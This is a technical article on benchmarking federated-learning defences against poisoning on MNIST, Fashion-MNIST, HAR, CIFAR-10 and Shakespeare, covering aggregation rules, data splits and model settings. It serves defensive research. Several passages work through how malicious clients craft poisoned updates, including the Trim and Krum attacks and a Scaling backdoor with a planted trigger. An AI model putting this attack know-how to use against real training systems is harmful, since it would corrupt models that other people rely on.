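# Benchmarking poisoning robustness in federated learning on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, HAR, CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare

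## What a poisoning benchmark for federated learning tests

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that own it. A central server sends the current model to a set of participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new version of the shared model, called the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that are useful for training but often too private to collect.

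Since the server never sees the data, it has no direct way to tell whether an update came from honest training. An attacker who takes over some clients, or registers fake ones, can make them send any numbers. This manipulation is called poisoning, and the clients under the attacker's control are called malicious clients. Much of the literature calls them "Byzantine clients", after a term for arbitrary misbehaviour in distributed systems. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical issues beyond the scope of their work.

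A poisoning benchmark simulates this situation. A researcher takes a public dataset, divides it among, say, 100 simulated clients, puts 20 of them under an attacker's control, trains a global model with a defence in place, and counts the model's mistakes on test examples that no client trained on. The score depends on the dataset, how it was divided, the model, the attack and the defence. Because a defence's robustness can only be scored against a particular attack, *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for such simulations, supplies both attacks and defences.

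### One round of training

A typical benchmark trains for 1,000 to 3,000 rounds. The global model, $w$, is a long list of numbers (its parameters). Each round has three steps.

1. The server sends $w$ to all clients, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each client $i$ starts from $w$, takes one or more steps of gradient descent on its local dataset $D_i$, and arrives at its own model $w_i$. It sends the server the difference, $g_i = w_i - w$.
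3. The server combines the updates into a single update $g$ by a formula called the aggregation rule, and moves the global model by $w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate.

Most of the defences in this literature consist of a change to the third step. The undefended baseline is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced:

$$g = \sum_{i} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i$$

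Here $|D_i|$ is the number of training examples on client $i$, and $N$ is the total over the clients taking part. A client with 300 examples therefore counts three times as much as a client with 100. Not all papers weight clients this way. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi et al., NDSS 2025) defines FedAvg as an average with equal weights. The two versions agree when every client holds the same amount of data. In HAR, a dataset of phone-sensor readings, clients hold between 281 and 409 training examples, so the weighted version gives the largest client almost 1.5 times the influence of the smallest.

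### One malicious client and five numbers

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data train honestly and send updates of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for a single parameter. The mean and median are both 1.0, so the server would raise the parameter by 1.0 under either rule.

Now the fifth client is malicious, and the attacker knows that the other four values add up to 3.7. To make the mean −1.0, the malicious client sends −8.7, because (3.7 − 8.7)/5 = −1.0. The server then moves the parameter by the intended amount in the wrong direction. The attacker could have chosen −100 or any other value for the mean, and could do the same to each of the model's thousands or millions of parameters.

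The median of −8.7, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 is 0.9. It has moved by 0.1, and a lower value from the malicious client would not move it further.

That small shift still matters because it recurs in every round. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) built the attacks in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* on this recurrence. In each round the malicious clients push every parameter against the direction in which it would otherwise have moved, and the deviations accumulate. The shift also grows with the disagreement among honest clients. If the honest values are spread five times as widely around 1.0 (−0.5, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5), replacing the last with a large negative number lowers the median to 0.5. Honest clients disagree in this way when they hold non-IID data, meaning data whose distribution differs from client to client, and real clients nearly always do.

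The example describes an untargeted attack, which aims to make the global model worse on all inputs. A targeted attack aims to cause specific errors on chosen inputs, such as every image that carries a small pattern the attacker has planted, without changing how the model handles other inputs. The two need different scores because the error rate on ordinary inputs may not reveal a targeted attack. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports a targeted attack against FedAvg on a non-IID division of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The error rate on ordinary test images was 0.02, slightly lower than the 0.04 without any attack, but the model gave the attacker's label to every image the attacker had chosen.

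### The aggregation rules

A Byzantine-robust aggregation rule is one designed to tolerate malicious clients. Most of the results compared below come from six such rules.

In Krum, the server keeps the client update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. For the five numbers above, with $f=1$, each score uses two neighbours; 1.0 scores 0.02, −8.7 scores about 180, and the server keeps 1.0.

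With trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately, discards the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest, and averages the rest. With $k=1$, the five numbers give (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0)/3, or about 0.87.

The median rule also works one parameter at a time and takes the middle value. It has no setting to choose, whereas Krum and trimmed mean both need an upper bound on the number of malicious clients. Benchmarks usually set this bound to the true number, which a real server would not have.

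FLTrust, the rule that Cao and colleagues proposed, gives the server a small clean dataset of its own, 100 examples by default. In each round the server trains on this data to obtain a reference update $g_0$, rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$, and averages them with weights

$$TS_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\bigr)$$

so that an update pointing away from the reference counts for nothing. The method stands or falls with the clean data. Cao and colleagues consider it cheap to obtain, and cite Google's practice of having employees type on its phone keyboard; Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues object that a server can seldom know how its clients' data are distributed, and that holding such data cuts against the privacy that motivated federated learning to begin with.

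GAS (gradient splitting) wraps an older rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, traced the failures of robust rules on non-IID data to the very large number of parameters and the differences between honest updates. The server splits each update into pieces, applies a rule such as the median to each piece, scores every client, and averages the $n-f$ whole updates with the lowest scores.

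FoundationFL, from Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, also keeps the older rules and changes their input. The server scores each client update by its distance from the extremes, adds copies of the highest-scoring update to the pool (by default, half as many copies as there are clients), and takes the trimmed mean or median of the enlarged pool. A sentence beside the paper's formula describes a high score as a sign of malice, but the formula and pseudo-code select the update with the highest score, and they are the version to implement.

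In the five-number example, FoundationFL's result depends on the attack. When the malicious client sends −8.7, the value farthest from both extremes is 0.7. The server adds two copies of it, which bring the median down to 0.7, worse than the plain median's 0.9. If the malicious client sends 0.6 instead, the server copies 0.9 and the median stays at 0.9. An example with one parameter isn't a fair test of a rule that measures distance across whole updates, but it suggests why FoundationFL was tested against both crude and subtle attacks.

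### Why proofs do not settle the matter

Several of these rules come with theorems. For trimmed mean, with $n$ clients holding $s$ examples each and $f$ of them malicious, the error that the attack can cause is of the order

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{f}{n\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}\right)$$

provided that the loss function is strongly convex, a condition that neural networks do not meet. For 100 clients with 600 examples each and 20 malicious clients, the expression in brackets comes to about 0.012, which sounds reassuring. But the $\tilde{O}$ notation hides a constant factor, as Fang, Cao and colleagues pointed out, and if that factor is 100 the bound is 1.2 and rules out very little.

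In experiments on MNIST with logistic regression, a simple classifier to which the guarantees apply, an attacker with full knowledge of the other clients raised the error rate from 0.12 to 0.52 under trimmed mean and from 0.14 to 0.80 under Krum. These results don't contradict the theorems, which describe behaviour as the amount of data grows. Someone choosing a defence needs to know how a particular model behaves after a particular number of rounds, and for now that requires running the simulation.

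### Cross-silo and cross-device training

Federated learning takes two forms in practice. In cross-silo training, the clients are a modest number of organisations, such as hospitals, each with a large dataset and a reliable connection, and all of them can take part in every round. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or similar devices, perhaps millions of them, each with little data and often offline, so the server works with a small random sample per round. The largest experiment of McMahan and colleagues had over 500,000 clients, each holding one person's posts on a social network, and used 200 of them at a time.

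Sampling clients changes how many malicious updates a defence must withstand in a round. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious. If all clients take part, every round has exactly 20 malicious updates, and the right setting for a trimmed mean is to discard 20 values at each end. If the server instead samples ten clients per round, an average of two are malicious, so the trimmed mean might be set to discard two values at each end ($k=2$). But about 32% of rounds, or about 640 in 2,000, will include three or more malicious clients, which is more than this setting allows for.

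Cao and colleagues and both Fang teams have all clients take part in every round by default. Their usual MNIST set-up has 100 clients with about 600 images each, so clients participate as consistently as a group of hospitals would, but each holds only about as much data as a phone. This simplification is reasonable for comparing aggregation rules, but the results are weak evidence about a keyboard app with a million users, where chance affects how many malicious clients are selected in each round.

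### How the five datasets came together

MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, HAR, CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare gradually became a test set for poisoning, without a committee choosing them. Some of the datasets come from work unrelated to attacks.

In 2016, McMahan and colleagues showed that FedAvg trains well with little communication, using three of the five datasets: MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and a text dataset that they built from Shakespeare's plays by making each speaking role a client. In *LEAF*, Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018) released a collection of datasets for federated learning that included a repackaged Shakespeare but deliberately left out the other four. They wanted every example to have a natural owner, and they said that artificial divisions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, though popular, do not realistically model a federated scenario.

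Fang, Cao and colleagues tested their poisoning attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format) and two small medical datasets. They divided the images among clients so that each group of clients had a surplus of one class. Cao and colleagues, a team that shared three members with the first, used the same method of division, kept MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and added CIFAR-10 and HAR. HAR was their only dataset with real people as clients, 30 of them. In 2025, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues kept all four datasets, added one of purchases and one of celebrity faces, and used no text. Minghong Fang is an author of all three papers, which partly explains the overlap in datasets.

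*AdaBFL* (Tang, Liu and Huang, 2026) is the first work to bring all five datasets together in this sequence. Tang, Liu and Huang describe their defence as a three-layer mechanism that adjusts the weights of several defence algorithms to suit the attack. They present it as addressing two faults in earlier rules, which protect unevenly across types of attack and rely on a dataset held by the server. A machine-compiled listing of its results on wizwand.com has an error rate for each of the four classification datasets and a perplexity for Shakespeare. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The listing also covers two other image datasets, TinyImageNet and Petimage. It omits the number of clients, the division of the data and the attack behind each figure, so readers can tell which datasets the comparison covers but little about how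 hard each test was.

| Work | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | HAR | CIFAR-10 | Shakespeare | Tests poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan and colleagues, 2016 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Caldas and colleagues, 2018 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019 | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Cao and colleagues, 2020 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
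| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Even a "yes" in the Shakespeare column is ambiguous, because "Shakespeare" can refer to several versions of the dataset. The 2016 version has 1,146 clients, the LEAF version has 1,129, and *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020), a study of training methods, used one with 715.

### Two questions for a benchmark

Researchers use a benchmark like this to answer two questions. The first is which of several defences does better on a given task. To find out, a researcher fixes the dataset, the division of data among clients, the model, the attack and the share of malicious clients, varies only the aggregation rule, and repeats the runs often enough to check that the gap is larger than the noise. Cao and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed against trimmed mean and median, FLTrust has an error rate of 0.20,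 compared with 0.72 for trimmed mean and 0.75 for median. The gap is strong evidence that FLTrust does better against that attack in that set-up.

The other question is whether a defence is robust in general, including under attacks, datasets, data divisions and shares of malicious clients that the experiment did not include. A single bad result can disprove a claim of general robustness. On an IID division of MNIST, where every client's data is drawn from the same distribution, Krum has an error rate of 0.10 with no attack. Its error rate is still 0.10 under the attack aimed at trimmed mean and median, compared with 0.13 for both of those rules and 0.16 for FedAvg. A benchmark with only that attack would have ranked Krum ahead of all three. Under the attack designed for Krum, its error rate is 0.90, the same as guessing among ten digits.

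The dataset and how it is divided among clients can reverse a ranking of defences, as the attack can. *BackDFL* (2026) compares defences against targeted attacks in decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange updates with each other without a server, so its evidence applies to the server-based case only by analogy. Under one of its attacks, with non-IID data, a variant of Krum held the highest attack success rate to 0.205 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.261 for a defence based on trimming. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, the Krum variant did worse, at 0.773 compared with 0.115. With IID data on GTSRB, it did better, at 0.060 compared with 0.110.

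A general claim about robustness would need to cover all these dimensions at once. Testing one defence on five datasets with twelve attacks, three ways of dividing the data and three shares of malicious clients takes 540 training runs, before any repetition. That grid still omits any attack that somebody later designs specifically against the defence.

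## Setting up the five tasks: data, models and clients

Besides picking a dataset, a researcher has to choose how many clients to split the data among, which examples each client holds, what model the clients train and for how many rounds. Each choice can change the error rate even without an attack.

The settings below for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, HAR and CIFAR-10 come from Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues' tests of FoundationFL, in which 20% of clients are malicious by default. They tested no text dataset, so the Shakespeare settings come from LEAF and two papers on robust training.

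### MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each have 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, so the model receives 784 numbers. The classes are the digits 0 to 9 in MNIST, and types of clothing and accessories in Fashion-MNIST. Both tasks use 100 clients, and training lasts 2,000 rounds on MNIST and 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST.

The model is a small convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides learned filters across the image to pick out local patterns. It has a layer of 30 filters and a layer of 50, each filter covering 3 × 3 pixels. After each of these layers, a pooling step halves the width and height of the grid. A layer of 100 ordinary units and ten outputs, one per class, complete the network. The number of parameters follows from this description:

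- first filters: 3 × 3 × 1 × 30 + 30 = 300
- second filters: 3 × 3 × 30 × 50 + 50 = 13,550
- 100 units, each reading a 5 × 5 × 50 grid: 1,250 × 100 + 100 = 125,100
- ten outputs: 100 × 10 + 10 = 1,010

The model has 139,960 parameters. Some software pads the image edges with zeros, which makes the last grid 7 × 7 and raises the total to 259,960. Anyone reproducing the experiment should report which version they trained.

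Other papers use "a CNN on Fashion-MNIST" to describe quite different setups. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Variance Reduction and Differential Privacy*, Zhang and Hu (2023) trained a network of about 1.6 million parameters. They divided the images among 6,000 clients with ten images each, and the server picked 100 clients per round for 180 rounds. They correctly call this division IID because every client draws from the same distribution. But ten random images cover only about 6.5 of the ten classes on average, so the clients' data differ a good deal.

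Clean error can vary by a factor of two even when the number of clients and the method of dividing the data are the same. On Fashion-MNIST with no malicious clients, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues report an error rate of 0.18 for FedAvg, whereas Fang, Cao and colleagues had earlier reported 0.09. The earlier study trained for 2,000 rounds with batches of 64 images, and the later one for 3,000 rounds with batches of 32. The batch size or some other difference in training could explain the gap. An error rate of 0.20 under attack would look excellent against a clean error of 0.18 but poor against one of 0.09.

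The published learning rates may also need rescaling. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues give 1/3,200 for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and HAR, 1/1,280 for their purchase dataset and 1/20,000 for their face dataset. Multiplying these rates by the corresponding batch sizes (32, 128 and 20) gives 0.01, 0.1 and 0.001, which suggests that their code sums the gradients of the examples in a batch, whereas most software averages them. If so, using 1/3,200 in software that averages will make the training steps 32 times too small. A quick way to check is to run FedAvg without malicious clients, which should reach an error rate of about 0.05 on MNIST.

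### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Each of 100 clients holds about 500 training images.

The small photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to classify than digits, and the usual model, ResNet-18, is much larger, with about 11 million parameters. It is an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry information past some layers, which makes a deep network easier to train. After 1,000 rounds of FedAvg without an attack, its error rate is 0.22.

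### HAR

The human activity recognition (HAR) dataset was recorded from thirty people who wore a Samsung Galaxy S II phone at the waist while standing, sitting, lying down, walking, walking upstairs and walking downstairs. The model has to identify which of these six activities a person is doing from the phone's motion sensor readings. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the dataset, lists 10,299 records, each with 561 features, which are quantities calculated from a short stretch of sensor readings.

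By default, six of the 30 people are malicious clients. Each person has 281 to 409 records, and three quarters of these, or roughly 211 to 307, are used for training.

Because the features already summarise the signal, a very simple model, logistic regression, works well. For each class, it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results plus a constant, then picks the class with the highest total. With 561 features and six classes, it has 561 × 6 + 6 = 3,372 parameters. After 1,000 rounds of FedAvg, the clean error is 0.05, the same as for MNIST.

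### Shakespeare

In the Shakespeare task, the model reads a stretch of dialogue and predicts the next character (a letter, space or punctuation mark). Each client is one speaking role in one play, such as Hamlet or Ophelia.

Versions of the Shakespeare dataset differ because people prepared the text differently. Caldas and colleagues count 4,226,158 samples across LEAF's 1,129 clients. Each sample consists of 80 characters and the character that follows them, according to the LEAF dataset card. The version distributed with TensorFlow leaves out roles with fewer than two examples, which reduces the number of clients to 715. FedLab's PyTorch version of LEAF reduces the 1,129 clients to 660 because of the sequence length it uses.

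The two robust-training papers, one by Zhang and Hu and the other *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* by Xu, Zhang and Hu, both use 715 clients and 37,784 samples for Shakespeare. LEAF has more than 100 times as many samples, but each requires only one prediction. In Zhang and Hu's set-up, the model makes a prediction after each of the 80 characters in a sample, so the 37,784 samples contain about 3.0 million predictions.

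The model is a recurrent network, which reads the text one character at a time and carries a running summary forward. Zhang and Hu use a common type called an LSTM (long short-term memory), with two layers of 256 units and a vocabulary of 90 characters. The parameters divide as follows:

- eight numbers to represent each character: 90 × 8 = 720
- first layer: 4 × (256 × (8 + 256) + 256) = 271,360
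- second layer: 4 × (256 × (256 + 256) + 256) = 525,312
- outputs: 256 × 90 + 90 = 23,130

The sum is 820,522, in line with the 0.8 million that Zhang and Hu give.

Training lasts 1,000 rounds. In each round, the server picks 100 of the 715 clients, and each makes one pass through its own data in batches of four samples. A client with the average 53 samples therefore takes about 13 gradient steps per round. McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg's training loss on Shakespeare can diverge when clients make many passes per round, and Caldas and colleagues reproduced the effect. Too many local passes could therefore make training fail in a benchmark even without an attack.

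Roles also vary widely in size. The average LEAF client has 3,743 samples, with a standard deviation of 6,212, so a few leading roles hold a large part of the text. If 20% of clients are malicious, they may control far more or far less than 20% of the data, depending on which roles they hold. A benchmark that weights clients by data should report the malicious share of both clients and data.

The Shakespeare task is also slower to run. In Zhang and Hu's experiments, a FedAvg run without attacks took 2.43 hours on Shakespeare and 0.24 hours on Fashion-MNIST. For Shakespeare, both Zhang and Hu and Xu and colleagues report next-character prediction accuracy rather than perplexity.

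### Dividing images among clients

HAR and Shakespeare are already divided among clients, but researchers have to divide MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 themselves. The simplest way is to assign images to clients at random, which gives an IID division. To make the clients' data differ, most work that builds on Fang, Cao and colleagues uses their label-skew split, which gives each client more examples of one class than of the others. For a dataset with $M$ classes, the split works as follows.

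1. Divide the clients at random into $M$ groups, one for each class.
2. Send each training example with label $y$ to group $y$ with probability $h$, and to each of the other groups with probability $(1-h)/(M-1)$.
3. Within the chosen group, give the example to a random client.

With ten classes and $h = 0.5$, an image of a 3 goes to group 3 with probability 0.5 and to each other group with probability 0.5/9, or about 0.056. Suppose there are 6,000 images of each digit and ten clients in each group. About 3,000 of the 3s go to group 3, or 300 per client, and about 333 go to each other group, or 33 per client. A client in group 3 therefore has about 300 images of a 3 and 33 of each other digit, so half of its 600 images belong to one class.

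At $h = 0.1$, each of the other nine groups also has a probability of 0.9/9 = 0.1, so every client receives 60 images of each digit on average and the division is IID. At $h = 0.7$, a client receives on average 420 images of its group's digit and 20 of each other digit. At $h = 1$, it receives images of only one digit.

The data are IID when $h = 1/M$, so the same $h$ produces different amounts of skew in datasets with different numbers of classes. Fang, Cao and colleagues set their default "degree of non-IID" to 0.5, which strongly skewed MNIST but left their two-class breast-cancer dataset IID.

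Results depend partly on how the malicious clients happen to be spread across the groups. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and placed at random, each group of ten has two of them on average. But in roughly one placement in four, at least one group has five or more, so at least half of the main holders of some digit are malicious. Repeated runs should redraw the placement as well as the model's starting parameters.

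The value of $h$ in the FoundationFL experiments on CIFAR-10 is unknown. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues report 0.5 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and say that HAR, purchases and faces need no artificial skew because they are already uneven. They give no value for CIFAR-10, even in the appendix that reports its results. They also leave CIFAR-10 out of the list of datasets for which the server adds half as many copied updates as there are clients, so anyone reproducing the results has to guess both settings. The obvious candidates for $h$ are 0.5, as for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 0.1, the IID case. It would be sensible to run both and report them separately.

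#### The Dirichlet split

Xu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 by another common method, which draws the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. This distribution produces random sets of shares that add up to one, and a parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven they are. In one version, each client draws its own set of class shares. With $M$ classes, a share has mean $1/M$ and variance

$$\frac{\frac{1}{M}\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)}{M\alpha + 1}$$

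Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. With ten classes, each class's share of a client's data has a mean of 0.1, a variance of 0.09/6 = 0.015 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. The shares approach equality as $\alpha$ grows. In the label-skew split with $h = 0.5$, a client has one share of 0.5 and nine of about 0.056, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The two settings are therefore about equally uneven by this measure. The standard deviations would be equal at an $\alpha$ of about 0.41.

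Label skew and Dirichlet splits pose different problems to a defence. Under label skew, each client has the same expected mixture of labels as nine others, so honest updates tend to form ten clusters. Under a Dirichlet split, one client may hold almost nothing but truck images while another has a fairly balanced set. An honest client with an unusual mixture then has no similar clients to cluster with, so an outlier-detection rule is more likely to mistake it for an attacker.

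A second version draws, for each class, the share that goes to each client. For CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and $\alpha = 0.5$, the number of images per client then varies too, with a standard deviation of about 220 around the average of 500. The value of $\alpha$ is therefore not enough to reproduce a split, so an experiment's report also needs to include the version and preferably the random seed.

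#### Natural splits

Real clients differ in ways that neither artificial method imitates. Everyone in HAR followed the same protocol of activities, according to the dataset's original paper, as quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *how to model human activity from smartphone data*. The clients therefore have broadly the same classes, but one person's walk produces different sensor readings from another's. By contrast, clients under label skew hold different digits but draw each digit from the same pool of handwriting. The roles in Shakespeare differ in vocabulary, subject and, above all, amount of text.

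LEAF's FEMNIST dataset is a naturally split alternative to MNIST for handwriting. Each client is one of 3,550 writers and holds 227 images of digits and letters on average. A researcher could use it to compare a natural and an artificial split on similar images, although its 62 classes make the task harder than MNIST.

A practical drawback of a natural split is that researchers can't adjust how much the clients differ. They can't make the 30 people in HAR more or less alike, whereas in an artificial split they can raise $h$ from 0.1 to 0.7 and see how this affects each defence.

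### Why model size matters

ResNet-18 has more than 3,000 times as many parameters as the HAR model. This affects Krum and other rules that judge an update by its distance from the rest, because distance adds up over all parameters, and a larger total makes a poisoned update harder to detect.

Suppose that honest updates scatter independently around their average, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$. Now a malicious client sends the exact average of the honest updates, but shifts one parameter by $\delta$. Its squared distance from an honest update is about $d\sigma^2 + \delta^2$. The malicious update is no farther from honest updates than they are from each other as long as

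$$\delta \le \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

$\sqrt{d}$ is about 58 for logistic regression on HAR and about 3,300 for ResNet-18, so the attacker can move one parameter by that many standard deviations. Trimmed mean and median would remove such a value, since they compare clients one parameter at a time. The attacker could also move every parameter by one standard deviation and stay within the same distance.

In real updates, parameters depend on one another and vary by different amounts, so the true margin is probably smaller than the formula gives. But Fang, Cao and colleagues recognise the weakness, noting that a single parameter can strongly influence the distance between two models. They cite this as the motive for Bulyan, which first uses Krum to select a set of updates and then applies a form of trimmed mean to each parameter.

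Defences that add random noise to protect privacy face a related difficulty. In Zhang and Hu's error bound for such a system, the error from the noise is proportional to $d$. Their method keeps only 30% of the parameters in each update, partly to reduce this error.

Fewer studies have measured the effect of size. Fang, Cao and colleagues found that error rates under attack were mostly higher on tissue images with 4,096 pixels than on MNIST, and lower on medical records with 30 features. They suggest that the data's dimension may be a reason. This is weak evidence, because the datasets also differ in their clean error and in how many classes and examples they have.

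Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, though they ran it for another purpose. They repeated their MNIST experiments with a network that has only one layer of filters. Without the pooling steps, each of its 100 units takes input from a much larger grid, so the network has about 2.0 million parameters, 14 times as many as the default (again without padding). Under the attack aimed at trimmed mean and median, the error rate went from 0.27 to 0.24 for trimmed mean and from 0.23 to 0.25 for median. Size hardly mattered for these two rules, as expected, since they treat each parameter separately. The experiment didn't include Krum.

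Comparing HAR with CIFAR-10 therefore changes both the data and the model. Training a second model on one of the datasets helps separate their effects. Logistic regression on MNIST has 784 × 10 + 10 = 7,850 parameters, close to the size of the HAR model, and Fang, Cao and colleagues showed that it trains to a usable error rate in 500 rounds.

### What the HAR test set measures

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues randomly assign 75% of each person's HAR records to training and the other 25% to testing, following Cao and colleagues. The random split matters because the records are not independent.

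Each record summarises a 2.56-second window of 128 sensor readings. Consecutive windows overlap by 50%, so each window shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after it. The UCI Machine Learning Repository page for an updated version of the dataset gives these figures, and Machine Learning Mastery gives the same ones for the original version.

A random draw scatters these neighbours across the training and test sets. For a test record in the middle of a recording, the chance that both neighbours are also in the test set is about 0.25 × 0.25, or 6%. The other 94% share at least half of their readings with training records. For about 56% (0.75 × 0.75), both neighbours are in the training set, so the model has trained on every reading in the test window, though in different combinations.

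The dataset's creators avoided this by assigning 70% of the 30 volunteers to training and 30% to testing, according to the documentation on Hugging Face. That works out to 21 people for training and nine for testing. No test window overlaps a training window, and the model is tested only on people whose data it wasn't trained on.

Drawing the test records at random should make the clean error lower than it would be for people absent from the training data, because the test records overlap in time with training records and come from the same people. It is harder to say how much lower, but logistic regression with 3,372 parameters can't memorise some 7,700 training records, so it should gain less from near-duplicates than a more flexible model would.

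The poisoning results put a rough limit on the effect. In one attack, malicious clients send large random numbers, which trimmed mean discards. The global model then learns from only 24 people, but the test set still includes all 30. Trimmed mean has an error rate of 0.07 on HAR both with and without this attack. Because these rates are rounded to two decimals, the true error can have risen by at most 0.01. The six people who supplied no honest training data make up about a fifth of the test set, so if the error for everyone else stayed the same, theirs can have risen by at most 0.05. The combined benefit of overlap and familiarity is probably no more than five percentage points for this model. That could still be large relative to the clean error, which is only 0.05 to 0.07.

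The choice of test depends on who will use the model. If an app will serve the same people who train it, testing on those people is reasonable, but the test records should come from a separate stretch of time. A researcher could reserve the last part of each recording and drop the window that straddles the boundary. The updated version of HAR includes the raw sensor signals, so a researcher could also cut new windows that do not overlap. If the model will serve people who did not train it, the test should hold out all of the records from some people. This is easy because the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists a person identifier with every record. However, it leaves 21 clients for training, so an attacker's share of 20% can only be approximated by four clients, or 19%.

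Running FedAvg once with each kind of test would show how much the choice matters, and logistic regression takes so little compute that there is little reason to skip this comparison.

Shakespeare has the same problem with overlapping samples, but in a more extreme form. The complete works contain roughly five million characters, so LEAF's 4.2 million samples of 80 characters each must overlap almost entirely. Neighbouring samples must typically share 79 of their 80 characters, and a random split would put nearly identical text in the training and test sets. In the TensorFlow version, each example is a continuous block of a role's lines, and whole blocks go to either training or testing. Every role appears in both sets, as every person does in HAR, but no passage is repeated across them through overlapping windows.

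### The settings side by side

The four classification columns follow Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, and the Shakespeare column follows Zhang and Hu. The CNN parameter counts assume no padding. Clean scores are for FedAvg.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | HAR | CIFAR-10 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 60,000 | 60,000 | about 7,720 | 50,000 | 37,784 samples in all, including test data |
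| Test examples | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 2,570 | 10,000 | included above |
| Classes | 10 digits | 10 types of clothing and accessories | 6 activities | 10 types of object | 90 possible characters |
| Input | 28 × 28 grey pixels | 28 × 28 grey pixels | 561 features | 32 × 32 colour pixels | 80 characters |
| Model | small CNN | small CNN | logistic regression | ResNet-18 | two-layer LSTM |
| Parameters | about 140,000 | about 140,000 | 3,372 | about 11 million | about 820,000 |
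| Clients | 100 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 715 |
| Clients per round | 100 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Rounds | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 32 | 40 | 4 |
| Division among clients | label skew, h = 0.5 | label skew, h = 0.5 | natural, by person | not stated | natural, by speaking role |
| Clean score | error 0.05 | error 0.18 | error 0.05 | error 0.22 | accuracy 0.65 |

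## Choosing the attacks, and what attacker and defender know

After choosing the data, models and clients, a researcher has to decide what the malicious clients send, how many of them there are, and what the attacker and defender know. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues run seven attacks by default, of which only Scaling is targeted.

| Attack | What the malicious clients do | Designed against |
|---|---|---|
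| Label flipping | train normally on wrong labels | no particular rule |
| Gaussian | send random numbers | no particular rule |
| Trim | send values just beyond the honest extreme for each parameter | trimmed mean and median |
| Krum | send near-identical updates that Krum will select | Krum |
| Min-Max | stay as close to every honest update as the two most distant honest updates are to each other | no particular rule |
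| Min-Sum | the same, with a limit on the sum of distances | no particular rule |
| Scaling | train on examples with a planted trigger, then enlarge the update | averaging |

To flip labels, an attacker only has to corrupt a client's data, and the client's software still runs as intended. The other attacks require control of the software, which is harder to get on a large number of phones.

In the Scaling attack, each malicious client copies its own examples, adds a trigger to the copies, such as a small pattern in an image, and gives them the attacker's label. It trains on the originals and the copies together, then multiplies the resulting update before sending it. If 20 of 100 clients send the same update, plain averaging shrinks it to a fifth of its size, so multiplying by five restores it.

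### Why an attack on one rule is a weak test of another

Fang, Cao and colleagues designed the Trim and Krum attacks. In the five-client example, the four honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. These values would raise the parameter, so in the Trim attack the malicious client draws a lower number, between 0.35 and 0.7. Suppose it sends 0.5. The median is then 0.9 and the trimmed mean 0.87, the same as when it sent −8.7. A more extreme value would not lower either result further and would be easier to detect.

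Against other rules, 0.5 is a poor choice. It lowers the plain mean only to 0.84, whereas −8.7 lowered it to −1.0, and it leaves Krum's output at 1.0.

In the Krum attack, one malicious client shifts every parameter of the global model it has just received by the same amount, $\lambda$, against the direction of honest training. The other malicious clients send near-copies of this update to make it look well supported. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and halves it until Krum would select the malicious update.

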